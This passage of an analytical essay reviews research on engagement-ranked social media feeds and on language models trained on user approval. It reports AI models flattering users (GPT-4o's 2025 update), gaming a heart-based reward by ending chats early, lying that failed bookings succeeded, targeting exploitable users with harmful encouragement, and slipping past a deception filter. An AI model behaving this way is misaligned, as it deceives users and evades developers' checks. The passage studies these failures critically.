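In an earlier study, *Social media's contribution to political misperceptions in U.S. Presidential elections*, Garrett (2019) found that using social media for political information had a small effect on false beliefs about Barack Obama in 2012, mostly among strong partisans. Li and colleagues also cite an experiment from 2020 in which people who gave up Facebook knew less about current events but became somewhat better at telling true claims from false ones. Because they gave up the whole platform, the ranking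 may not be responsible for these changes.

### Effects that these experiments would miss

In the large 2020 experiments, "no detectable effect" means roughly that any average effect was smaller than 0.03 standard deviations. If half the population believes a false claim, an effect of 0.03 standard deviations would change the share who believe it by 1.5 percentage points. Across 200 million users, that would be 3 million people, though most people would call a change of 1.5 points small.

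An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. If false posts shifted the beliefs of the most exposed 2.5% of users by half a standard deviation and had no effect on anyone else, the average would move by only 0.0125 standard deviations. The experiments would need far more heavy consumers to detect this reliably, and heavy consumers of conspiracy theories may be less willing than others to volunteer for a study. A small group can still do serious damage. The rioters in Southport were a tiny share of those who saw false claims about the attacker, and their beliefs would barely have changed the average in a survey.

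The experiments are also limited by their duration, since three months is short compared with the years over which people form political views. Small effects might add up over those years or fade as people forget what they read, and none of these experiments ran long enough to show which.

Participants also interact with people who are not in the experiment. If the ranking changes what their friends repost or what publishers produce, that change reaches both groups, so it cancels out of the comparison.

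A feed could also leave people worse informed by crowding out accurate news, even if it doesn't persuade them of anything false. An experiment that only removed bad sources would not detect this effect. *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust* describes a field experiment that instead paid people to follow news accounts, and it found the benefits listed in the title. X's ranking more than halved the share of posts from news organizations, so it might make beliefs less accurate mainly by keeping people from seeing news. However, the chronological feed in the Meta experiment showed people more political content, and they did not know more afterward.

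### If the harm to beliefs is small

Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* that the public overestimates average exposure to false content, the role of algorithms in that exposure, and social media's responsibility for wider problems such as polarization. (Nyhan also worked on the Meta experiments.) The 2020 Facebook data support them on average exposure. The evidence on algorithms is more mixed, because the Facebook result depends on demotion and nobody has run a comparable experiment on false content elsewhere.

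Even if false posts in feeds rarely change anyone's mind, engagement is still a poor proxy for accuracy. How far a proxy diverges from its target depends on what the ranker selects, while the harm depends on how much people rely on the result. A ranker that promotes fabricated stories therefore has the same flaw whether or not readers believe them. If they don't, the flaw does less harm, and a regulator or a company has less reason to make large sacrifices to fix it.

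In 2020, Meta was demoting sources that its fact-checking partners had repeatedly flagged, so low exposure on Facebook that year also does not show that engagement and accuracy went together. Meta has since ended those partnerships in the United States. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues warn that exposure "could increase considerably" as a result, and say that their experiment is no longer possible there.

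## What users say they want, and ranking by other signals

Engagement can diverge from what users want as well as from the truth. The gap between engagement and what users want is easier to measure because it requires no fact-checking. Researchers can show people posts from their own feeds and ask whether they want more like them. The answers are stated preferences, while economists call preferences inferred from behavior revealed preferences. A ranker trained on clicks and replies uses revealed preferences, so it can serve users badly even if it predicts their behavior perfectly.

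### Two feeds rated by the same users

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison on Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 American users, the researchers collected the first ten posts in the ranked feed and the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed. The users then rated the posts in random order. (Efstratiou and colleagues later reused these feeds.) The table gives the average difference between the ranked and chronological feeds, in standard deviations.

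| Outcome | All posts | Political posts |
|---|---|---|
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Author is hostile to the other political side | not asked | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side after reading | not asked | -0.17 |
| Reader wants to see posts like this | +0.06 | -0.18 |

Overall, users wanted the ranked feed's posts slightly more than the chronological feed's, but they wanted its political posts slightly less. The gap for political posts was 0.18 standard deviations. If ratings followed a bell curve, a random political post from the chronological feed would be rated higher than one from the ranked feed about 55% of the time.

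Ranking made people use Twitter far more but barely improved their opinion of what they saw. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites Bandy and Lazovich's finding that users whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

The lower rating for political posts has more than one possible cause. The ranked feed adds posts by strangers, and it contained more political posts from the other side (16%, compared with 11%), which many users would rather not see. People may also tell a researcher that they dislike angry posts because that answer sounds better.

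Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed ranked by stated preference. They sorted each user's roughly 20 posts by that user's ratings and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing the other side's posts. Hostility toward the reader's own side fell, while hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. Milli and colleagues warn that such a feed could reinforce what people already believe. It could also hide corrections, since the people most likely to rebut a rumor popular on one side are often on the other.

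Because users could answer only "yes", "indifferent" or "no", many posts tied, and Milli and colleagues tried breaking ties in favor of the less hostile post. This greatly reduced hostile content without increasing exposure to the user's own side. The simulation had only 20 posts per user to choose from, half of which Twitter had already picked for engagement, so a platform choosing from thousands might get a different result. The researchers also did not check whether the posts were true.

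### Replies and users' values

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) asked 715 American X users about their values rather than about individual posts. The users completed a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and tolerance, in September and October 2024. A language model labeled the values expressed in posts from accounts the users followed, and the researchers estimated which values made a post more likely to appear in the For You feed. They then correlated the order in which users ranked the values with the order in which X amplified them. A correlation of 1 would mean the two orders were identical, and -1 would mean one was the reverse of the other.

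| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values that X amplified | -0.229 | -0.041 |
| Values in posts the user liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts the user reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts the user replied to | -0.070 | 0.056 |

The posts available from followed accounts matched users' values fairly well, with a correlation of 0.302 and no difference between the parties. So people had chosen accounts that suited them, but the posts X selected from those accounts tended to go against their values, at least for Democrats. A replication gave -0.199 for Democrats and +0.037 for Republicans. The finding for Democrats is fairly solid, and the one for Republicans is close to zero in both studies.

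Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies are responsible. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded reactions, but Twitter's 2023 formula weighted predicted replies far more heavily than predicted likes. If Democrats argue in the replies to posts they object to, the ranker may learn to show them more such posts, leading to more replies.

The evidence for this loop is thin. The team had 961 labeled reactions from 149 people, and only about 65 of those reactions (6.8%) were replies, divided between two parties. The study is also observational, and Epstein and colleagues say that others still need to test the mechanism causally. A simpler possibility is that the ranking favored traditional values for everyone, which would fit Democrats worse even if they never replied to anything. X amplified conformity, security and tradition and held back caring and concern for others, and the correlations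 appear to use one set of amplification estimates for the whole sample.

Likes and reposts, which made up the great majority of reactions in the study, went mostly to posts that matched users' values. Stanford HAI's news article on the study, *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), goes beyond the data when it reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with.

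In response to the study, Nikita Bier, by then X's former head of product, also pointed to replies, writing that "the largest contributor of seeing ragebait was the reply predictor", according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Bier said that X had since given predicted replies to friends' posts a "15x boost" (a fourfold increase in the published code), and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. He had access to internal data but published none of it.

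This complicates proposals that treat a reply as a sign of thought, such as Li and Gao's gated score. Epstein and colleagues come close to the opposite view, calling likes and reposts "more intentionally curatorial". *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* also found that posts about the opposing political side drew especially many comments and angry reactions.

Both views can be right because they concern different targets. Suppose a newspaper accurately reports a policy that half its readers hate. The article gets many angry replies, so a gate that requires replies would promote it. That is the correct decision if the target is credibility, but the readers who replied may not want more articles like it.

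### Users who view more than they want to

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how even a well-meaning platform could misjudge its users' preferences. In their example, a party guest absent-mindedly finishes a bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, but the guest was hoping somebody would take it away.

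In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, each user has an impulsive side and a considered side, and the considered side's preferences count as what the user really wants. A user views one item after another. Each item is worth v̄ on average to the considered side, and takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. After each item, the considered side still wants more with probability q. With probability p, the item appeals to the impulsive side, and the user goes on to the next one whether or not the considered side wants to. They call p "moreishness".

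A visit has two phases. The user first views 1/(1 − q) items on average, gaining v̄ − W from each. The considered side has then had enough, but the impulsive side keeps going for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W. Engagement T and the user's net benefit S are therefore

E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

E[S] = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, the considered side doesn't open the app. The table uses invented values, with v̄ = 2 and W = 1.

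| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As moreish as the user will tolerate | 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The last two rows have the same engagement, but the user's benefit is 0 in one and 10 in the other. A platform that records only the length of visits can't distinguish them. If it keeps making posts more moreish, engagement rises until the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, maximizing engagement always leaves the user with zero benefit.

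Moreishness isn't always bad, since gripping posts are often better posts. If v̄ in this example rose with p, as 2 + 0.8p, the user's benefit would increase until p reached 0.5 and then decline, while engagement would keep rising until p was about 0.9. Engagement would therefore be a good guide to the user's benefit only at first, and the engagement data wouldn't show where the benefit began to fall.

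*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* reports an experiment on this conflict. It compared recommendations that matched what people ideally wanted with recommendations that matched what they actually wanted in the moment. People were less likely to choose the ones that matched their ideals and enjoyed them less, but they felt their time was better spent and were more willing to pay for the service and use it again.

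The model does not account for whether content is true. A fabricated headline that people click on and regret would count as moreish. But someone who still wants conspiracy videos after thinking about it has no inner conflict, so a platform that perfectly served that person's considered preferences would keep recommending the videos.

### From clicks to watch time to surveys

YouTube has changed its proxy more than once. In 2012 it switched from maximizing clicks to maximizing a combination of clicks and watch time. Cunningham and colleagues report that, according to YouTube, clicks fell at first but more users kept coming back in the long run. A click measures the appeal of a title and thumbnail, so watch time was an improvement. But watch time is close to what Kleinberg and colleagues mean by engagement, and it also rises when viewers can't stop watching.

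YouTube later lowered the scores of videos that a classifier labeled trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and passed that of a comparison group. YouTube also began asking a sample of viewers what they thought of particular videos, and trained a model to predict how everyone else would answer. One version of the survey offered the choices "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding", presumably because people rarely choose anything below 4 on an ordinary five-point scale. None of these published results includes a measure of false content.

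Facebook found a similar delay when it removed some of its quality signals, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. Companies typically test a change for only a week or two before launching it, and a test that short would have favored removing the signals.

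Cunningham and colleagues wrote their paper after a workshop with 18 participants, most of them from the industry. Five of the seven platforms represented already used surveys about individual posts in their ranking. However, predictions of how users will answer these surveys are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so its model explained about 4% of the variation.

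Meta now uses such a survey to rank Facebook Reels, its short videos. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that the company's earlier rules were right only 48.3% of the time when they identified a video as matching a user's interests. A model trained on survey answers was right 63.2% of the time. In a test on more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and engagement rose by 5.2%. Violations of Meta's content rules fell by 0.34%. The survey asks how well a video matches the viewer's interests, so a viewer interested in miracle cures could truthfully give the highest rating to a video about a fabricated cure.

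Depending on the question, a survey can also end up measuring the company's own target. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, all at Meta, asked users how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. The answers predicted next-day visits better than engagement or Meta's other survey questions did. In a 14-day test, ranking with these answers improved engagement, retention and measures of content quality.

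In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, retention is a sensible signal to use because the user's considered side decides whether to open the app. But the user returns whenever a visit is worth anything, so retention alone doesn't show whether people are glad to have the platform or find it barely worth visiting.

Adding up users' ratings of individual posts would also miss what they want from a feed as a whole, because someone may want one post about a war but not twenty. Participants in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, thought about their feeds as a whole. They wanted a balance of perspectives and weighed trustworthiness against relevance.

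### Approval across divides and re-ranking

Another approach, often called bridging, is to favor posts that people on opposing sides both like. This makes it harder for a post to rank highly by flattering one group at another's expense. An internal Facebook study of comments in 2020 found that content with a politically mixed audience tended to be of much higher quality than content that appealed to one side.

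Researchers have tested alternative rankings without the platforms' help, using browser extensions that rearrange the feed before the user sees it. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) compared five of them on Facebook, Reddit and X, with 9,386 participants over six months around the 2024 US election. On average, the alternatives reduced hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations, including a 1.5-point drop, on a 100-point scale, in the gap between how warmly people felt about their own party and the other. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X.

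The increase on X suggests that the platform's ranking wasn't even the best one for engagement. The version closest to bridging, which replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable, did not produce that increase. It reduced time on X and, considered alone, had no significant effect on hostility. The two versions that significantly reduced hostility were one that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, and one that added articles from 95 credible news sources.

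Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on social media, by 0.038 standard deviations. The version with added news was among the worst on this measure, perhaps because news is often unpleasant or because the articles displaced posts that people valued. It also didn't improve participants' knowledge of the news, although news made up as much as 15% of their feeds. Stray and colleagues did not measure belief in false claims.

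Piccardi and colleagues made a narrower change to the order of posts on X, targeting those that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity and support for political violence. In one experiment, they pushed these posts far down participants' feeds, which cut exposure by 91%. After a week, participants felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party on a 100-degree scale. In a parallel experiment, adding such posts made participants feel 2.5 degrees colder.

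Neither change had a significant effect on engagement, but the study was too small to rule out an effect large enough to matter to a company. When hostile posts moved down, people liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group, and reposted 0.46%, compared with 0.74%. If those differences are real, likes fell by 16% and reposts by 38%. Piccardi and colleagues did not check the posts for accuracy, and their ranking would not have moved down a false post that wasn't hostile.

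Users can also choose the ranking objective. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants re-ranked their feeds by values they chose, and the resulting order did not correlate with that of the engagement feed. This approach has the same weakness as Milli and colleagues' simulated feed. Epstein, whose team has built a browser extension for ranking by values, told 404 Media that feeds in which people see only their own values would be "a very scary and dark reality".

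### Which alternatives reduced falsehood

Cunningham and colleagues describe tests of new ranking signals, but they report a change in exposure to misinformation for only one. In 2020, Facebook predicted whether users would call a political post worth their time and used the prediction in ranking. Views of misinformation fell by 12% over 15 days. This is encouraging because the question wasn't about truth and nobody had to check the posts first. But the figure comes from one short internal test, and Cunningham and colleagues do not report how the change affected engagement.

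Ranking posts by users' survey answers can also conceal a company's judgment about what is true. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. Workshop participants noted that a company can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial demotion. The company can then say that it is following users' preferences, although it chose the question because of the results it produced.

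Community Notes, X's volunteer fact-checking program, applies the bridging idea to accuracy by favoring notes that win approval from people who usually disagree. Twitter's researchers found in 2022 that such notes did better on both helpfulness and correcting false information. That result is about notes, however, and ranking posts by the same test would misjudge some of them. An accurate report that one party refuses to accept would fail, while a claim that honey raises testosterone might pass easily because neither party has a reason to object.

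A ranker can instead include credibility in the score. *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection* (2026) combines human ratings with an automated system that looks up evidence about each post, then balances the resulting credibility score against the platform's original ranking. At one setting of the balance, the method came within 4% of the theoretical optimum on both goals for users who engage with only a few posts, but it did less well for people who scroll further. These figures measure how well the method solves the mathematical problem, assuming the credibility scores are right. A fabrication that both the raters and the automated system accepted would keep its place or move up, and publishers would have a reason to learn what the system accepts.

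## What happens when language models are trained on user approval

A feed can only promote posts that somebody has already written. If fabrications do well, publishers have to notice and write more of them, which takes time. A language model writes its own replies, so training it on users' reactions combines the roles of ranker and publisher in one system. The model can write new flattery for each user rather than only promote flattering posts that already exist.

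### From a thumbs-up to a reward

Companies usually train on approval through reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to a prompt, software gives each reply a number called the reward, and the model is then updated to make high-scoring replies more likely. Users can't react to every draft, so the company may first train a second model, the reward model, to predict their reactions from past conversations. A feed's ranker makes the same kind of prediction. Companies also combine rewards for helpfulness, safety and approval, each with its own weight, much as X adds up weighted reactions.

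### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, staff could see something was wrong. That night they changed the standing instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

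In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed itself for having "focused too much on short-term feedback". According to its second account, published on May 2, the update combined several changes, including one to ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

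Engineers can easily do this by accident. If the primary signal has a weight of 1 and they add another with a weight of 0.25, the primary signal's share of the total falls to 80%, although nobody has changed its weight. (These weights are invented, since OpenAI didn't publish the real ones.)

OpenAI's tests before the launch missed the problem. The model generally did well on offline tests, which score it on fixed sets of prompts, but none of those required for a launch measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Those tests counted thumbs, preferences between paired replies, and usage. These measures included the proxy that OpenAI had just added to training, so a flattering model could pass the tests for the same reason that training had rewarded it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI launched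 it anyway because of the users' reactions, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The episode involved real users and a major product, and the company had little reason to invent a failure of its own. The evidence about the cause is weaker, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal to see whether the flattery disappeared. Neither account includes a figure for how much sycophancy rose or information on whether the model made more false statements.

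### Hearts on Meta's chatbot

Meta has published a more controlled test. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model on the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. About 0.1% of replies get one. The team chose hearts partly because new users who gave them more often were more likely to still be active a week or two later.

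Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts, and randomly assigned users to them. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
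|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. The moderate version's gain is less certain, with a plausible range of about 1% to 19%.

The farewells are a clear case of Goodhart's law. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, probably because people send hearts when a pleasant conversation is ending. The reward model learned this correlation, but ending a conversation early doesn't make it pleasant. The trained model began saying goodbye to people who had not finished, and the aggressive version sometimes did so on every turn. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

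Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because the helpfulness score has no natural zero. The gaps between scores are easier to interpret. The team trained the helpfulness model with the standard Bradley-Terry method, in which annotators prefer the higher-scoring of two replies with probability 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the gap between their scores. If the published scores use that scale, a gap of 0.25 means annotators would prefer the baseline's reply to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time. The loss is modest, but it conflicts with the paper's claim that training maintained helpfulness and safety. The rate of unsafe replies also rose, from 11.4% to just under 13% in both trained versions.

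The team found that the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones, so training the chatbot on hearts did little to reward accuracy. They did not report whether its replies became less accurate.

Han and colleagues suggest counting predicted hearts only when a response also scores well on helpfulness, though Meta's team had not tried this when they published. The suggestion is close to Li and Gao's proposal for feeds, in which likes count for little unless a post is also expected to draw replies.

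### Ratings from people who met the model again

Clicking a heart takes a second, so a more careful judgment might be a better proxy. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PRISM-X*, using ratings that 1,500 people had given to chatbot replies in 2023. They trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one on everyone's ratings pooled and the other with an added component for each person's tastes. In 2025, 530 of the same people, from 52 countries, talked to both versions and to two models that hadn't had this training, without knowing which was which.

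People preferred the trained versions, rating them 4.3 and 5.8 points higher than the original model on a 100-point scale. A language model that graded the conversations also scored the trained versions 0.50 points higher for sycophancy on a 10-point scale. They acted more like a friend (+0.63) and gave more specific answers (+0.46).

With the other traits and reply length held constant, each extra point of specificity went with a rating 4.9 points higher, and each extra point of sycophancy with a rating 2.3 points higher. Multiplying these figures by how much the model changed on each trait gives about 2.2 points for specificity and 1.1 for sycophancy. This estimate is rough because it treats correlations as causes, but it suggests that approval rewarded a useful quality more than flattery. However, the grader judged whether answers were concrete but did not check their accuracy, and a model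 can sound specific by making up details.

Sycophancy also escalated within conversations, which ratings of single replies would miss. When a model's reply was more sycophantic, the user's next message tended to be more sycophantic too, but the effect of users' messages on the model's replies was larger.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (November 2026) challenges the idea that users' tastes are the main source of sycophancy. It follows three openly documented models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, through each stage of training. Sycophancy appeared to arise mainly in pre-training, when a model learns to predict text, and in supervised fine-tuning, when it learns to imitate example replies, both of which come before training on preferences. The paper also objects that blaming users' preferences draws attention away from developers' decisions, even though developers tend to benefit when sycophantic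 models increase engagement.

This result is compatible with the others because it concerns where sycophancy first appears, while Kirk and colleagues measured what extra training on approval adds to a model that has already been through those stages. But it means a chatbot's sycophancy is not, by itself, evidence that its developer trained it on thumbs-up clicks.

### Users who reward harmful advice

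The experiments at Meta and on the PRISM ratings measured average users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens if some users reward replies that harm them. Testing this on real people would be unethical, so language models simulated the users and rated each conversation. In each round, the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations were used as good training examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as bad ones. The model being trained was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to be safe.

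The team built four settings, and the model learned a different way to win approval in each:

- Users with harmful habits wanted encouragement, and the model gave it. In one conversation it praised a pharmacist's plan to sell the pharmacy's medication to pay for gambling.
- Users wanted to book tickets, but the booking tool always failed. They couldn't see the error, and the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.
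- Users were unsure whether to try something risky, and the model left out the drawbacks.
- Users asked political questions, and the model agreed with their views, however extreme.

The false booking confirmations are the closest of these to fabricated content. The model made up a fact because the user could not check it before giving feedback.

In the first setting, the team then made only some users "gameable", meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them and give everyone else sensible advice. To see why training favors this, suppose gameable users rate encouragement 10 and good advice 5, while other users rate encouragement 2 and good advice 8. The model then gets the highest ratings by encouraging the gameable users and giving the others good advice.

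| Policy | Average rating with 2% gameable users |
|---|---|
| Encourage everyone | 2.16 |
| Give everyone good advice | 7.94 |
| Encourage only gameable users | 8.04 |

The targeted policy gets the highest average approval, so training moves toward it if the model can distinguish between users. A company that watched only the average would see a slight improvement.

At first, the model could identify gameable users from profiles that described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. In follow-up tests where half the users were gameable, it could still identify them from much less information. When the profiles differed only in that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, it learned to tell them apart by color preference. When both groups began with identical messages and the model had to judge from the conversation, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable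 users and 20% of those with others.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first made ordinary safety examples up to 75% of the training data, which did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks. They then used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model switched from lying to talking users out of the trip, for instance by raising doubts about the weather. The filter missed many of these replies, although its instructions said that hiding an error from the user counts as deception. Scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often barely changed after the harmful training, and they showed no difference for the model that targeted 2% of users.

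Williams and colleagues specified the simulated users' preferences, and they acknowledge that some of the setup is unrealistic. Real booking tools usually work, and a risky choice doesn't reliably make people happier with the chatbot that recommended it. The results are good evidence that models can learn through training to find and exploit flaws in feedback, but they don't show how many real users give feedback with such flaws. For evidence from real people, Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people evaluating them on factual and coding questions.

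### Competing for simulated likes

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, ran the experiment most like a social media feed. They gave news articles to two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, and asked for posts that would get the most likes while staying faithful to the facts. For each article, a model wrote two posts, and 20 simulated users each chose the one they would give a like. One training method taught the model to imitate the winning posts. The other, called text feedback, also taught it to predict the users' comments on both posts.

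The paper's summary reports that a 7.5% increase in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. Both figures are correct but easy to misread. The first means that the trained model's posts beat the untrained model's 57.5% of the time, where 50% would be a tie. The second is a rise from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49 out of 1,024. Both come from the run with the largest increase in disinformation. The full results for social media are mixed:

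| Simulated audience | Model and method | Win rate against untrained model | Posts labeled disinformation, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Qwen, imitation | 55.4% | 1.66% → 3.97% |
| Biographies | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Biographies | Llama, imitation | 52.8% | 7.78% → 6.64% |
| Biographies | Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |
| Demographic profiles | Qwen, imitation | 52.4% | 2.70% → 2.38% |
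| Demographic profiles | Qwen, text feedback | 55.7% | 2.70% → 4.79% |
| Demographic profiles | Llama, imitation | 55.1% | 5.86% → 4.39% |
| Demographic profiles | Llama, text feedback | 55.8% | 5.86% → 5.66% |

Engagement rose in all eight runs, but disinformation rose in only three and fell in five. The scores before training give a rough measure of the noise. The instructions for writing posts do not mention the audience, so an untrained model should score about the same with either audience. Yet untrained Llama scored 7.78% in one set of runs and 5.86% in the other, a gap nearly as large as its biggest fall after training. Disinformation rose with both audiences only for Qwen trained with text feedback.

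A post counted as "disinformation" if it contained a number that was not in the article. In El and Zou's example, the article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80. That is a fabrication, but the measure would also count a correct figure that the model remembered from elsewhere, and it would miss an invented quotation. A language model labeled the posts. People agreed with it on 18 of 20 posts, but that sample is too small to establish its accuracy when only a few posts in a hundred are at issue.

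El and Zou conclude that competition "consistently erodes alignment". Their results for sales pitches and populist campaign language support this better than their social media results do, because both misrepresentation and populism rose on average with each audience. On social media, training for likes sometimes increased fabrication even when the instructions forbade it, but often didn't. One reason may be that the simulated users saw only the posts and not the article, so they couldn't directly reward or punish accuracy. Invented figures would then become more common only if they happened to go with a style that the audience liked.

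### What a simulated audience can and cannot show

El and Zou's simulated audience also included odd personas, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and an actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. To check whether the results held for people, they showed human participants pairs of sales pitches. Participants preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), nearly the same as the 55.9% in simulation. This is encouraging, but the choices came from only 38 people and 49 products, so they are less informative than 925 independent votes. The check covered only sales appeal. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalize fabrications, which might reduce the problem.

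Kirk and colleagues made a more thorough comparison by repeating their experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated users put the four models in the same overall order as the real ones and rewarded sycophancy to a similar degree. Simulated users can therefore give a fair idea of which model people will prefer on average, and perhaps of whether flattery helps.

The simulator was much worse at predicting individuals' preferences. After holding its own conversations, it picked the real person's favorite of the four models 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favorite 69% of the time. The simulator's poor performance on individuals matters for the finding about targeting, which depends on differences between users. The simulator also ranked the first model it was shown as best in 45% of trials and the last in only 7%,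 while real people showed only a slight bias toward the last.

Simulated users flattered the chatbot far more than real users did. After being flattered, the chatbot became less sycophantic in its next reply to simulated users but more sycophantic in its next reply to real ones. A company that tested for escalating flattery with simulated users could therefore miss it.

In simulations of whole social networks, safety-trained models that play the users often drift toward agreement instead of the conflict seen on real platforms, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), some underlying models always attracted engagement and others never did. When four models shared a network, the choice of model explained 31.7% of the variation in engagement. Some of the apparent popularity in such a simulation may come from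 one model's bias toward another's style, and El and Zou raise the same possibility about their own audience.

We lack an experiment that trains a model on real users' reactions and then fact-checks its replies. Meta's test of hearts had real users, random assignment and three strengths of training. Checking a few thousand replies from each version for accuracy would have shown whether the extra hearts came with more false statements.

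## Which lessons carry over to more capable AI systems

Feeds and many AI models are both built to maximize a predicted score, so some researchers treat feeds as an early warning about more capable systems. A finding about feeds applies to those systems only if they share the mechanism that caused it, and Goodhart's law covers several mechanisms.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four variants, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

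In the regressional variant, the metric equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high metric also selects for noise that happens to be high. If the goal and the noise are independent bell curves of equal width, a post that is 4 units above average on the metric will typically be only 2 units above average on the goal. Feeds fit this pattern. On X, ranked posts had nearly five times as many likes as chronological ones, yet users in a separate study wanted the ranked posts only 0.06 standard deviations more. But the other variants could produce the same gap, and no feed study isolates the regressional one. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* suggests that this variant is just the ordinary error of any imperfect measure and hardly deserves to be called Goodhart's law.

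With noise of this kind, extra optimization brings less improvement than expected but does no harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that this depends on how often the metric and the goal differ by an extreme amount. If very large gaps are common enough, pushing the metric higher can make results worse by the standard of the goal. Facebook's post scores averaged in the hundreds, but a few reached a billion. If a post's value to its readers varies much less than its score, the gaps between score and value are also extreme, though nobody has published measurements of value for the highest-scoring posts.

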